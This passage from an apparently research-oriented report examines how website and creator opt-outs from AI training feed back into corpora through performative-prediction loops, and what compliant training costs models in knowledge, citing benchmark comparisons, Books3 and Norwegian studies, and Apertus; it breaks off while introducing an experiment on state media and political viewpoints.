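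q(x) ∝ p(x)(1 − r(x, M))

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and replaces the division by Z. The developer trains a new model on these data and releases it, people react, and r changes again.

Researchers call a prediction performative when it influences what it predicts. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives the example of traffic forecasts, which can send so many drivers to a recommended road that it jams. In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues introduced performative prediction, a general framework for such cases in which each model leads to its own data distribution and the developer repeatedly retrains on the latest data.

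A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it brings about produces the same model again. In the case of opt-outs, a model would be stable if training on the data left after people opted out in response to it produced that same model. Further retraining would then change neither the model nor the corpus, even if much of the original data was missing.

Retraining does not always reach such a point. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, restate the standard condition, which uses three quantities:

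- ε measures how far the data can move when the model changes by a given amount.
- β measures how strongly a change in the data can alter the direction in which training pushes the model.
- γ measures how sharply the model's error curves upwards around its best setting.

If εβ/γ is less than 1, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most that number. At 0.5, for example, at most about 3% of the original distance remains after five rounds. If the value is 1 or more, retraining may still settle, but this is no longer guaranteed. The guarantee therefore requires people's reactions to be mild compared with how firmly the data determine the model.

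A stable model can still perform poorly. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (Kabra and Patel, 2024) gives an example in which the model shifts both the average of the data and their spread. If the average moves by half as much as the model does, and the spread also grows by half as much, the stable model's expected error is twice the lowest achievable. Retraining doesn't find the better model because it treats the current data as fixed. Similarly, a developer who trains on whatever material remains ignores the possibility that a different model would have driven fewer people away.

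Kabra and Patel also show that a model retrained on a fixed number of examples each round may never settle completely, because each sample differs a little by chance. The model keeps moving around the stable point, though larger samples make these movements smaller.

### Leaving because the model works badly

People who get poor results from a service tend to stop using it. If the service learns from its users, their departure can make it worse for similar people who stay. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied this loop using the example of a speech recogniser that makes more mistakes with minority accents. In their equations, a group's size in the next round equals the number of current users who stay plus newcomers. Fewer stay when the group's average error is higher. Because the developer minimises the average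 error over all users, a large group influences the model more than a small one.

A toy model with invented numbers illustrates the loop. One group supplies 70 units of data and another supplies 30. In each round, each group loses a percentage of its data equal to half the other group's share of the total, on the assumption that a model serves people worse when more of its training data come from others. The larger group therefore loses 15% of its data in the first round, and the smaller group loses 35%.

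| Rounds completed | Larger group's data | Smaller group's data | Smaller group's share | Smaller group's loss in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0 | 30.0 | 30.0% | 35.0% |
| 1 | 59.5 | 19.5 | 24.7% | 37.7% |
| 2 | 52.2 | 12.2 | 18.9% | 40.5% |
| 3 | 47.2 | 7.2 | 13.3% | 43.4% |

Both groups shrink, but the smaller one shrinks faster, and each loss makes its next loss larger. If the groups had started equal, each would have lost 25% and they would have stayed equal. But even a small gap would grow. A group that started with 49% of the data would have 48.7% after one round and would keep falling behind.

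Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen under their equations. In one example, a model must give a single number to two groups whose correct answers are −1 and 1. If the groups are the same size, the best compromise is 0, which serves both equally well. But under one plausible rule for how many people stay, any small imbalance grows, and the only other equilibria are models that fit one group alone. In a simulation of a different task, two groups began with 1,000 users each and gained 1,000 newcomers each per round. The first model served both groups well, but random differences in accuracy started the loop, and after 500 rounds one group supplied almost none of the data.

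*Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also begins an example with shares of 70% and 30%. The group with the higher error loses share to the other in proportion to the difference in errors. The smaller group falls to 26% after one round, and the process stabilizes only when nobody from that group is left. A loop can therefore become stable because a group has left, without the model having learned to serve it.

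Newcomers may keep a group in the data without stopping its share from falling. If 14 units of new data from the larger group and 6 from the smaller one were added to the toy model each round, the smaller group's data would approach 12 units, where departures would match arrivals. The larger group's data would keep growing because hardly anyone would leave, so the smaller group's share would still fall towards zero.

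*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Tekin and colleagues, 2019) gives conditions under which a group's share, once it starts to rise or fall, keeps moving in the same direction. The main condition is that when a group gains share, the next model must keep more of its members and fewer of the other group's. The paper also shows that making a model fairer by one measure may not stop the decline if people leave for another reason. For example, equal error rates would not retain publishers who object to not being paid.

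The developer could miss the loop by checking only average results. In the toy model, 21% of all data disappears in the first round and 15% in the third, so the service seems to be improving, but the smaller group's loss rate rises from 35% to 40.5%. The average improves because the people with the worst experience make up less of the remaining data, an effect that *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) also describes.

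This loop applies to data from a model's own users, such as chatbot conversations, voice recordings and ratings. If a chatbot handles Hungarian badly, Hungarian speakers may use it less and provide fewer conversations for training, though they would not necessarily publish fewer web pages in Hungarian.

For web text, the loop occurs only if a model's mistakes lead sites to refuse access. A newspaper might refuse because it fears that a chatbot will attribute false statements to it, and a model that loses access to the newspaper may then make more mistakes about it. On Stack Overflow, however, people mainly stopped posting the questions that ChatGPT answered well.

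### Leaving because the model imitates too well

If artists withdraw because an image generator copies them convincingly, the loop should limit itself. The next generator has less of their work to learn from and copies them less well, so fewer artists have a reason to stay away. Hashimoto and colleagues assume that people leave because of a model's errors, so their equations do not cover this case. The toy model below was made for this report, and its numbers are again invented.

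Let s be the fraction of artists' work that is available for training. Assume that a model trained on all of it imitates the artists perfectly, and that imitation weakens in proportion as s falls. Assume also that perfect imitation leads artists to withhold 60% of their work, and weaker imitation proportionally less. The fraction available for the next model, s′, is then

s′ = 1 − 0.6s

The first model can train on all the work, and it imitates so well that only 40% remains available for the second. The second imitates less well, so 76% is available for the third. The next three models have 54%, 67% and 60%, and the swings continue to shrink around 62.5%, where the share is stable because 1 − 0.6 × 0.625 = 0.625.

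The loop limits the loss, but 37.5% of the work is still missing at the stable point. The swings die out because artists withhold only part of their work even when imitation is perfect. If they withheld all of it in that case, the equation would be s′ = 1 − s, and the corpus would alternate forever between all the work and none of it.

Hardt uses an equation of the same form for predictions in general. Each new model is β times the previous model plus a part that does not depend on it. (This β is unrelated to the one in the stability condition.) A positive β makes predictions self-fulfilling, and a negative one makes them self-defeating. Without any correction, retraining settles whenever β lies between −1 and 1. In the toy model β is −0.6, which is why the swings occur and why they shrink.

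If artists never reverse their opt-outs, the available fraction stays at 40% instead of recovering to 76%, even though the second model imitates them less well.

Old copies can have the same effect on new work. Suppose developers keep all the pictures they collected for the first model, and these are enough for later models to imitate the artists just as well. The artists then have as much reason to withdraw as before, and developers still receive only 40% of new work.

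The lasting fall in uploads on LOFTER suggests that withdrawal can continue after its immediate cause is gone, although artists there still faced imitation by other generators. Some news sites later removed their blocks, so refusals are not always permanent.

Artists may also reason differently about old copies. Someone who withholds work to weaken a competing model achieves less if the model can already draw on plenty of similar work. In *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI*, Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025) analyze a platform that pays creators who share their work. They find that sharing becomes more attractive when the AI already has more content, while creators who supply a large part of the total are more inclined to withhold. An artist who withdrew to weaken the model could therefore give up and return because of old copies, but one who withdrew in anger would not return for that reason.

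The two loops also remove different material. When people leave because of errors, the corpus loses examples of what the model already does badly and the gap widens, whereas departures over imitation remove examples of what it does well. Losing readers or sales to a chatbot can have the same effect as imitation, since a publisher has most to fear from a model that summarises its articles accurately. Both loops could affect a single corpus, for example if Hungarian speakers abandoned a chatbot while popular illustrators withheld their drawings.

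### When people can choose between developers

People who leave one AI service can often move to another. In *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when several developers retrain on data from their own users while each group of users shifts towards the service that works best for it. For example, people might take creative writing to one chatbot and homework questions to another, and each chatbot would then receive more data on its speciality.

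Dean and colleagues prove that the total error, summed over all groups and services, never rises in this process. Once the process settles, each group normally uses a single service. A group can remain split between services if they all suit it perfectly, but a small change in the groups' needs can end this split. The result is more hopeful than those for a single developer, because a group that one service fails can become the main audience of another.

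The researchers also ran a simulation based on Californian census data, in which three services predicted commuting times for six racial groups. The groups ranged from 1.2% to 61% of the population. Each began split almost evenly between the services and eventually settled on one.

In another simulation, with 50 groups, adding services lowered the total error but left some groups worse off. The process can also settle on a division of users that is much worse than the best possible one.

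The framework includes a "null learner" that never changes, to represent opting out altogether. A group that prefers the null learner to every service gives no developer any data, so none learns to serve it better.

The theory fits private chatbot conversations, which normally go to one company, as well as exclusive licences and newspapers that allow only one developer's crawler. It fits Common Crawl less well, because a site that opts out of this shared archive gives no developer an advantage over its rivals.

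### Missing data and the guarantee of convergence

Most results on performative prediction assume that the developer can observe all the data that a model influences. Valdrighi and colleagues examine what happens when the developer can learn from only some cases. Their main example is a bank that sees every loan application but learns about repayment only for the applicants it accepts.

In a simple version, all applicants would repay, but the bank's model rejects the 90% who belong to one type. The bank observes repayments only from the other 10%. Retraining on those cases pushes the model towards favouring the accepted type as strongly as its settings allow. Retraining with information about everyone would have removed the preference.

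The model in this example does not affect the applicants, so the failure comes entirely from the missing cases. Retraining only on observed cases may therefore no longer be guaranteed to reach the stable point that complete data would have produced, and may instead settle on a very different model that looks correct on the available data.

The researchers also simulated 400 rounds of lending, with 100,000 applicants in each and a model that affected people's credit scores. A method that reused data from earlier rounds did almost no better than retraining on the latest accepted applicants, because the earlier data had similar gaps. A more cautious method, which assumed the worst within a range of possible outcomes among rejected applicants, came closest to the result with complete information. The researchers also prove a limit on how far such a method can be from that result.

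A web corpus resembles this case because the developer trains on a selected part of the pool, and the selection may depend on an earlier model. But website owners decide which pages a crawler may use, while the bank itself decides whose outcomes it sees. The bank also knows something about the people it rejects, which the cautious method requires, but a developer who respects an opt-out may know little about the missing pages beyond their address. However, web data collected before an opt-out can include pages from the sources that later withdrew, so it may be more useful than the bank's old records.

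### How well the theory fits web data

Some assumptions behind the stability condition are wrong for large language models. The condition requires the model's error to have a single lowest point, as a bowl does, but the error of a large neural network has many low points. It also requires a small change in the model to produce only a small change in the data. That is hard to reconcile with Shoptet's new default setting, which added an opt-out to thousands of shops at once.

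Old material and outside events fit the theory better. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, divide the data into a part that responds to the model and a part that does not. The second part makes retraining more likely to settle. For example, if half the data are independent of the model, the reaction in the other half can be twice as strong before retraining is no longer guaranteed to settle. An unfiltered stock of old web pages could serve as the independent part.

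The independent part can also change, for example after a court ruling or when a hosting company adopts a new default. There is then no single stable point to reach. Retraining can follow a slowly moving target, but Lee and Zrnic's bound on the cumulative error grows with the total distance the target moves.

For a small developer, most opt-outs may be independent of its own model. News sites began refusing AI crawlers in response to OpenAI and other large companies, not to the Swiss developers of Apertus. The Apertus team respected those refusals, so its corpus shrank because of other companies' behaviour. Changing its own model would not have brought many of those sites back. The companies whose models provoke the withdrawals have more influence over the loop, although each is also affected by opt-outs that its competitors provoke.

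Older data also slow the change in a corpus. Suppose a developer has ten units of old text, of which 80% is reputable, and adds one unit for each new model, of which 64% is reputable. The reputable share would fall to about 78.5% for the first new model and to 72% for the tenth. If the developer instead applied current refusals to all the old text, the share would drop to 64% immediately.

The effect of withdrawals on the model depends on whether the sources that leave differ from those that stay. Hardt considers an idealised language model with unlimited training data, which learns how often each word follows a given stretch of text. If half the pages about football disappear, but in the remaining pages the same words follow each stretch of text equally often, the model's predictions about football do not change. The amount of text on each subject can vary without harm, provided every relevant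 context still appears.

The 80/20 example is more serious if reputable and misinformation sites give opposite answers to the same question. If each site answers it once, in the same context, the withdrawals reduce the share of reliable answers from 80% to 64%, and the idealised model would reproduce the new proportions. A real model has limited data, so it can also get worse at rare subjects when some of the text about them disappears, even if the sources agree.

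Hardt's results on strong feedback are encouraging, but they depend on part of the data remaining independent of the model. In his example, clicks depend 90% on a platform's ranking and 10% on the quality of the items. With suitable limits on how strongly the model responds, repeated retraining eventually ranks the items by quality.

He finds something similar when language models learn from a mixture of human text and the previous model's output. If 10% of the data for each new model is fresh human text, the gap between the model and human text shrinks by 10% per round. The gap shrinks more slowly if developers also keep all the earlier output. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey *Performative Prediction*, likewise report that generative models trained partly on their own output stabilize if the generated share is small enough.

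These results assume that the fresh text represents human writing as a whole. If it comes only from people who have not opted out, retraining moves the model towards what those people write. More text from them would bring the model closer to their writing, but it could not make up for the missing text of those who opted out.

The evidence from real opt-outs does not yet show which loop is stronger. The studies of Unsplash, DeviantArt and news sites measured how people reacted to AI, but they did not track how those reactions affected a later model or how the same people then responded to that model. To tell the loops apart, researchers would need to know whether a model trained without a group's material led more of that group to leave or some of them to return.

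## What compliant training does to a model's knowledge

When websites withdraw from a corpus, the next model may know less about whatever those websites covered. Fan and colleagues tested this by comparing two otherwise identical models, one trained on the full corpus and one on a compliant corpus, which leaves out pages from sites that had opted out. The difference in their performance is the data compliance gap. Its size depends on the model's size and design, the amount of training text, and the subject of the test, so a model with no gap on one test may have a large gap on another.

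### Two ways to measure the gap

Measuring the effect of refused pages exactly requires two complete training runs, one with the pages and one without. A method that takes less compute adds the pages only during the cooldown, the final phase of training, in which each new piece of text changes the model less and less. The researchers take a model trained only on compliant text and run its cooldown twice, once on more compliant text and once with refused pages mixed in. This gives only an estimate, because the refused pages might have a different effect if they were included throughout training.

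Fan and colleagues used both methods on models with 1.5 billion parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts. (The larger Apertus model has 70 billion.) For the exact method, each model was trained on 100 billion tokens of either FineWeb-Edu or its compliant version, which is 8% smaller. Other pages replaced the refused ones, so both models trained on the same amount of text. The comparison measures the effect of a different mix of pages, but does not test what happens when a developer runs short of text.

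### Almost no change in general knowledge

On ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the compliant model scored slightly higher on average than the full one. A third model, whose training data also excluded the 1,158 news publishers, had about the same average.

| Training corpus | Average score on ten tests | Average without WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 42.5% | 41.4% |
| Compliant | 42.8% | 41.1% |
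| Compliant, with news publishers also removed | 42.6% | 41.4% |

The compliant model's lead comes entirely from WinoGrande, a test of ambiguous sentences with two possible answers per question. The compliant model scored 57.5% and the full model 52.2%, while guessing would give 50%. On the other nine tests together, the full model was 0.3 points ahead. Differences this small are probably due to chance. (The paper gives an average of 42.6% for the third model, but that model's ten scores average nearly 42.8%.)

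Some of the tests were also unlikely to show a gap. CommonsenseQA offers five answers to each question, so guessing gives 20%, and all three models scored between 20% and 21%. A model that cannot yet answer such questions will not get worse at them when opted-out data is removed.

Fan and colleagues also used Pinocchio, a test that sorts factual questions into six types. The compliant model did noticeably worse on two of them: facts that appear in tables, lists or databases, and claims altered to mislead a model. The researchers suggest that tables are common in scientific and biomedical documents, and that newspaper articles help a model resist false claims. Many sites that publish such material refuse crawlers. The researchers did not test either explanation separately.

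Removing all the news publishers did not lower scores on Pinocchio's questions about political claims or about facts that change over time. Fan and colleagues conclude that newspapers may matter less than expected, because other sites republish their articles or report the same facts. But the questions about changing facts come from edits to Wikipedia articles, and those about politics come from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The test therefore mostly covers facts that at least one other website had recorded, and these are the most likely to remain in the training data when newspapers are removed.

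### A gap in medicine

For the less compute-intensive method, the researchers added pages from sites that had opted out, covering three subjects: news, medicine, and mathematics and science. Only medicine showed a consistent gap. The medical pages came from nine sites, including WebMD, Healthline and the journal publisher BioMed Central. PubMedQA consists of questions drawn from biomedical research papers, and one part of Pinocchio covers claims about public health and science.

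| Test | Total training | Compliant text only | Refused medical pages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 100 billion tokens | 57.4% | 57.0% |
| PubMedQA | 1.7 trillion tokens | 61.4% | 63.0% |
| Pinocchio, health and science | 100 billion tokens | 41.5% | 42.1% |
| Pinocchio, health and science | 1.7 trillion tokens | 44.5% | 46.9% |

The gap was clearer after longer training, at 1.6 points on PubMedQA and 2.4 on Pinocchio. Some of the 2.4 points may be due to chance, since adding mathematics and science pages also raised the Pinocchio score by 1.1. A caption in the paper's appendix describes the gap as less prominent with longer training. That may be true of Pinocchio as a whole, but these medical results show the opposite.

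Medicine may also stand out because the researchers added far more of it. The refused medical pages contained about 10 billion tokens, compared with 1.4 billion for mathematics and science and 1 billion for news. The researchers mixed each set into a compliant collection of 4.5 trillion tokens in proportion to its size. In a cooldown of 100 billion tokens, the model would therefore have trained on roughly 220 million tokens of refused medical text and about 22 million of refused news.

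One test of knowledge about recent events used questions from Reuters articles published in 2021 or later. Adding refused news changed the score from 65.1% to 64.6%, but the mix contained so little news that even useful articles might not have moved the score. The test also provides little evidence about events after mid-2023, when many newspapers began blocking crawlers.

### What the models learned from the *New York Times*

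Fan and colleagues also tested for knowledge from one newspaper that had opted out, the *New York Times*. They gave each model the openings of 12,800 *Times* articles from the full corpus and compared its continuations with the originals. The longest stretch of matching text was about 8% shorter on average for the compliant model. It also picked an article's true continuation from four options slightly less often, 48.6% of the time compared with 50.6%.

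The researchers then asked both models 1,000 multiple-choice questions about facts in the articles. The full model answered 28.9% correctly and the compliant model 27.5%. This difference is only 14 questions and could easily be chance, though the researchers interpret it as a loss of knowledge. Both models also scored close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

More training made as much difference as access to the newspaper. After 1.7 trillion tokens of compliant text, the model answered 30.2% of the questions correctly, more than the full model had after 100 billion tokens. Adding refused news during the cooldown did not raise the score. The longer-trained model could have learned the facts from reprints or from other newspapers' reports of the same events.

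### Repeated facts and rare facts

A model's average scores can stay level while it loses particular facts, because some facts appear on many sites and others on only a few. Suppose each website has a 60% chance of opting out, roughly the share of reputable news sites that refuse at least one AI crawler. A fact found on only one site would have a 60% chance of disappearing from the training data. If five sites reported it and decided independently, the chance that all five opted out would be 0.6⁵, or about 8%. With ten sites, it would be 0.6%.

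If k sites carry a fact and each independently opts out with probability r, the chance of losing the fact completely is rᵏ, which falls quickly as k grows. But sites may not decide independently. Five newspapers with the same owner may all adopt its policy on the same day, so a fact that appears only in those five is almost as likely to be lost as a fact that appears in one. Medical publishers may also opt out for similar reasons, which could help explain why medicine showed a gap when general knowledge did not.

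Standard tests mostly cover facts that appear on many sites, such as the boiling point of water or the causes of a famous war. If 20 of a test's 1,000 questions depend on facts found on none of the remaining sites, a model that fails all 20 loses only two percentage points. A patient who asks about a rare side effect described on one specialist site would notice the loss much more than the two-point drop suggests.

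A fact can also become harder to learn while remaining in the corpus. Models usually need several exposures to a fact before they can recall it reliably, so a drop from three sources to one may matter, but a drop from 3,000 to 1,000 probably would not.

### Books inside and outside Books3

*Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025) tests this argument on commercial models using Books3, a collection of about 195,000 books that a programmer, Shawn Presser, copied from a pirate library for training language models. The study compares six models' knowledge of 6,349 books in the collection with their knowledge of 6,567 books outside it.

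In the "name cloze" test, the model had to fill in a name hidden from a short passage, without being told which book the passage came from. The test used up to 100 passages per book, each containing a single name. Names are hard to guess from a sentence or two, so a correct answer suggests that the model has seen the text or something very close to it.

A direct comparison would have been misleading, because the pirate library might have favoured popular books that many websites also quote. Jia and Nagaraj instead used publication years, because Books3 contains unusually many books from 2011 to 2018 and few from after 2020. They estimated how much better the models did on books from the well-covered years, then converted this into the effect of being in Books3. This method, called instrumental variables, works only if a book's publication year affects the score solely through whether the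 book is in Books3.

| Model | Average share of names correct | Estimated gain from Books3 | Gain relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12% | 2.8 points | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 2.3 points | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15% | 1.3 points | 9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 14% | 1.0 point | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16% | 1.1 points | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | None detectable | – |

The gain was larger for less popular books, as the argument from rare facts predicts. Reviews, summaries and quotations can partly replace the text of a famous novel, but an obscure book may have none. The estimated effect was negative for the most popular books, those with more than 1,000 reader reviews. Jia and Nagaraj call this puzzling, and it is a reason to doubt that the method fully isolates the effect of Books3.

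Other effects of publication year could make Books3 look more useful than it was. A book from 2022 has had fewer years to collect reviews and quotations than one from 2014, and may have come out after a model's training data ended. The researchers got similar results after adjusting for popularity and reader ratings, but this only partly deals with the problem.

The study could also understate the effect. Jia and Nagaraj needed the full text of every book to write the test, which they got from Library Genesis, another pirate library. If a developer had also trained on that library, the model would have learned from some of the books outside Books3 too. Most of the companies have not disclosed whether they used either collection, so Jia and Nagaraj infer this from the models' answers.

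The legal scholar Matthew Sag argues in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* that filling in a name measures memorization rather than performance, and reveals "almost nothing" about whether a model can summarise, reason or follow instructions. This is a strong objection to using the 21% to 23% figures to set the price of a licence. It matters less here, because the question is whether a model can still recall material that was available in only a few places. Even so, a model might fail to recall a character's name but still describe the plot correctly, so the test cannot show how much useful knowledge is lost when a text is removed from the training data.

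### A language with less text

In a language with fewer websites, each publisher supplies a larger share of the text, and other sites are less likely to repeat it. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) tested this for Norwegian with models of 7 billion parameters. Norway's culture ministry had asked the National Library for evidence to help design a payment scheme for authors.

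The base corpus had 40 billion words of web pages, public documents, out-of-copyright works and other material that publishers did not control. The extended corpus added 26 billion words of books and newspapers from publishers, and more foreign-language text to keep the balance between languages. The models trained on each corpus ran for the same number of steps. Across 28 tasks, the model trained on the extended corpus scored 6.7% higher on average than the one trained on the base corpus.

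To see which material helped, the researchers took the finished base model and continued training copies of it on different parts of the publishers' collection:

| Material added | Change from base model |
|---|---|
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | +6.5% |
| Newspapers only | +6.4% |
| Non-fiction books only | +3.2% |
| Fiction only | −1.4% |

Nearly all the benefit came from the newspapers, although they contained half as many words as the books. The copies also had more training than the base model, which could explain part of their gains. But extra training alone was not enough, because the copy trained only on fiction got worse on average, although its output was more varied.

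Removing 1,158 news publishers from an English collection had almost no effect, while adding newspapers to a Norwegian one helped considerably. But the Norwegian models were also nearly five times as large as the English ones, and their developers had access to most of the newspapers ever published in the country, including paywalled articles that a web crawler would not have collected. The Norwegian study therefore shows what a model gains from publishers' archives, which is probably more than it would lose if the same publishers blocked crawlers.

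The base and extended versions performed almost equally well when the researchers started from Mistral 7B, a French company's model trained mainly on English that already knew other languages. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that extra text helps less once a model has been trained on enough, or that Mistral 7B had already been trained on similar material. The company has not published its training data, so they could not tell which explanation was right.

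The project's results also prompted a small opt-out. After seeing evidence of what their text was worth to a model, some rightsholders objected to the release of models trained on newspapers that an earlier agreement had covered. The researchers removed about a billion words and trained new models. The withdrawal was too small to matter, and the new models performed as well as the originals.

### Larger models trained on permitted text

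*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes two 7-billion-parameter models trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, a much stricter rule than excluding sites that opt out. They performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained on unlicensed text with a similar amount of computation. This shows that a capable model does not need refused pages, but much stronger models have appeared since the Llama models came out in 2023.

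Apertus is a larger example, and its developers removed opted-out sites from old crawls too. In *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the 70-billion-parameter model scored 65.2% on MMLU, a test of exam questions in 57 subjects. Llama 3.1 70B scored 75.9% and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B scored 83.3%. Apertus did better in other languages and had the highest score in the comparison on XCOPA, a multilingual test of common sense.

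Xu and colleagues compared version 1.5 with newer models on six tests of factual knowledge, before the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot:

| Smaller models | Average | Larger models | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 43.5% | Apertus 1.5 70B | 47.3% |
| Marin 8B | 42.9% | K2-V2 70B | 48.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 42.6% | Olmo 3 32B | 51.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.1% | Qwen3.5 27B | 67.7% |
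| Qwen3.5 9B | 60.1% | | |

The smaller Apertus model performs about as well as Marin and Olmo, whose developers also publish their training data. The larger one does worse than Olmo 3, which has fewer than half as many parameters. Both Apertus models perform far worse than Qwen3.5.

These differences do not measure the data compliance gap, because the models differ in much more than how their developers treated opt-outs. The Apertus team devoted a large share of the training data to languages other than English, which left less room for the English text that helps models score well on many tests. The team also excluded restrictively licensed material and used the Goldfish objective to limit memorization. The first version did not go through the reinforcement learning that other developers use to improve mathematics and coding.

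The team's own choices probably held the larger model back further. Xu and colleagues got better results when they doubled its learning rate, which controls how much each batch of text changes the model, and concluded that the original rate was probably too low. They then gave the model only half the additional training they had planned, to save computing time for the next project.

Version 1.5 also improved without using refused pages. After both versions were trained as chatbots, the larger model scored 76.5% on MMLU, up from 70.1% for the earlier version, and the smaller one scored 70.5%, up from 60.6%. Opt-outs therefore did not cause all of the earlier shortfall.

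In *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026), Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds on Apertus, says that relying on public data in line with copyright can cause a "slight quality gap". His colleague Federico Magnolfi estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Neither statement separates the effect of opt-outs from differences in money, computing power and method.

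### From small models to frontier models

Fan and colleagues warn that the gap might be different in larger models, which memorize text more easily and from fewer repetitions. On their *New York Times* questions, the Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters scored 24.4%, and the one with 7 billion scored 36.4%. If a small model learns little from a page in its training data, removing the page makes little difference, but a larger model might have learned much more from it.

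The Books3 results fit this explanation. The collection made no detectable difference to Llama 3.1 8B but improved the 70B version. Testing only the smaller model would have suggested that these books did not matter.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found that model size has a similar effect when developers remove pages for poor quality. They trained models of many sizes on a sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it, which kept between 2% and 50% of the text. The smallest models did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample. Models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample when trained for long enough.

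That experiment does not measure the effect of opt-outs, which remove much less text and tend to remove it from better sources. Mohri and colleagues also repeated small samples many times during training. But their result shows that the ranking of two corpora can reverse as models grow, so we cannot tell from a comparison at 1.5 billion parameters which corpus is better for a model hundreds of times larger.

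Greater size could also narrow the gap. A capable model can work out a missing fact from several partial accounts, or rule out wrong answers by reasoning. On the same *New York Times* questions, GPT-4o scored 89.8% and DeepSeek-R1, which had written the questions, scored 91.7%, both without being given the articles. These scores do not show whether the models had trained on the newspaper, learned the facts elsewhere or found the answers easy to guess. To measure the gap at this scale, a company would have to train a frontier model, or at least run its final training phase, both with and without the refused pages.

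### When a model can look up the answer

The tests so far mostly measure what models remember. A chatbot with retrieval can look up a fact that its model never learned, so users may not notice the gap. When Fan and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 the relevant article, its score rose from 91.7% to 99.0%, and nearly nine-tenths of its errors disappeared.

That is close to the best case, because the researchers had already found the right article, which a working system has to do itself. The Zurich agency Liip tested Apertus in a search tool for the city's residents and got an inaccurate answer about Zurich's population. According to Ibrahim, this was partly because the retrieval software had not chosen the most recent source. Better training data would not have fixed that part of the problem.

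Retrieval also needs access to the page. A newspaper that refuses training but allows search can fill the gap its opt-out leaves in the model's knowledge, at least for users whose chatbot looks things up. Many news publishers do this with OpenAI, blocking its training crawler but not its search crawler. If a newspaper refuses both, the chatbot has to rely on other sites' accounts.

Looking things up helps less when nothing in a model's training suggests what to look for. Suppose a patient describes an unusual symptom without mentioning a recent change of medicine. A model that has learned that the symptom can be a rare side effect might ask about medicines and then search for the details. Without that training, it might search only for common causes, even if its crawler is allowed to access the page with the answer.

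## What selective withdrawal may do to a model's values and viewpoints

A change in who wrote a model's training text can lead the model to describe a government more favourably, or take a different side on immigration, even if it loses no measurable knowledge. For opt-outs to have this effect, the people who withdraw must hold different views from those who stay. The sources used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from its corpus, must also affect its answers to contested questions. Finally, the effect must last through post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how the model answers.

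Experiments give good evidence that pretraining sources matter, at least when researchers add a lot of one kind of text. The evidence on post-training is mixed. There is little direct evidence about the views of those who withdraw.

### The views of those who withdraw

Researchers know more about the reliability of the sites that refuse AI crawlers than about their politics. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that reputable news sites refuse crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do, but the way they grouped sites prevents a comparison of left and right. To count as reputable, a site needed high ratings for accuracy and credibility and one of four labels: pro-science, least biased, left-centre or right-centre. Outlets labelled simply "left" or "right" were in neither group.

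Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that politically neutral outlets blocked GPTBot more often than strongly partisan ones. A corpus that excluded the outlets that blocked it would therefore lose more neutral news than partisan news.

The political effect also depends on what the corpus originally contained. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify samples of training documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all four pretraining datasets, by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one. In Dolma 3, the main dataset behind Olmo 3, 3.84% of documents were left-leaning and 2.17% were right-leaning. If owners withdrew 30% of the left-leaning documents and 10% of the right-leaning ones (invented rates), the ratio would fall from 1.77 to about 1.38.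 The corpus would be more balanced, even if the withdrawn documents were the more accurate ones.

A site's country or language is weak evidence of its owner's views, since Lawenda traced most of the higher Czech and Slovak opt-out rates to platform defaults. If a developer removed every Czech shop with Shoptet's default opt-out, the corpus would mainly lose product descriptions.

How a news outlet is funded may matter more. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that state-owned media can afford to leave their articles open, while independent outlets need income from readers and have begun to restrict access or sue AI companies. If so, opt-outs would remove independent reporting and leave official accounts in place. The researchers offer this as a possible explanation for what they found in training data, not as a measured difference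 in opt-out rates.

People who object to AI may be the most likely to remove their writing, which would leave later models with a more favorable picture of it. A study of LOFTER found some evidence of this among artists, since those who disliked AI were among those who cut back most. But the study counted artworks, and a robots.txt file does not record what the site's owner has written about AI, so neither can show whether essays critical of AI are disappearing faster than enthusiastic ones.

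### How pretraining sources change a model's answers

Ceron and colleagues also compared the positions taken in training documents with the models' own answers on eight policy issues, including migration and social welfare. The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match, but each correlation was calculated from only eight data points. The four pretraining datasets also resembled one another closely, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model would probably match another model's training data almost as well as its own. The result is consistent with data shaping opinions, but it does not show that changing the data would change the answers.

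Waight and colleagues tested this directly with Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had learned from relatively little Chinese text. They continued pretraining it on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles scripted by the government
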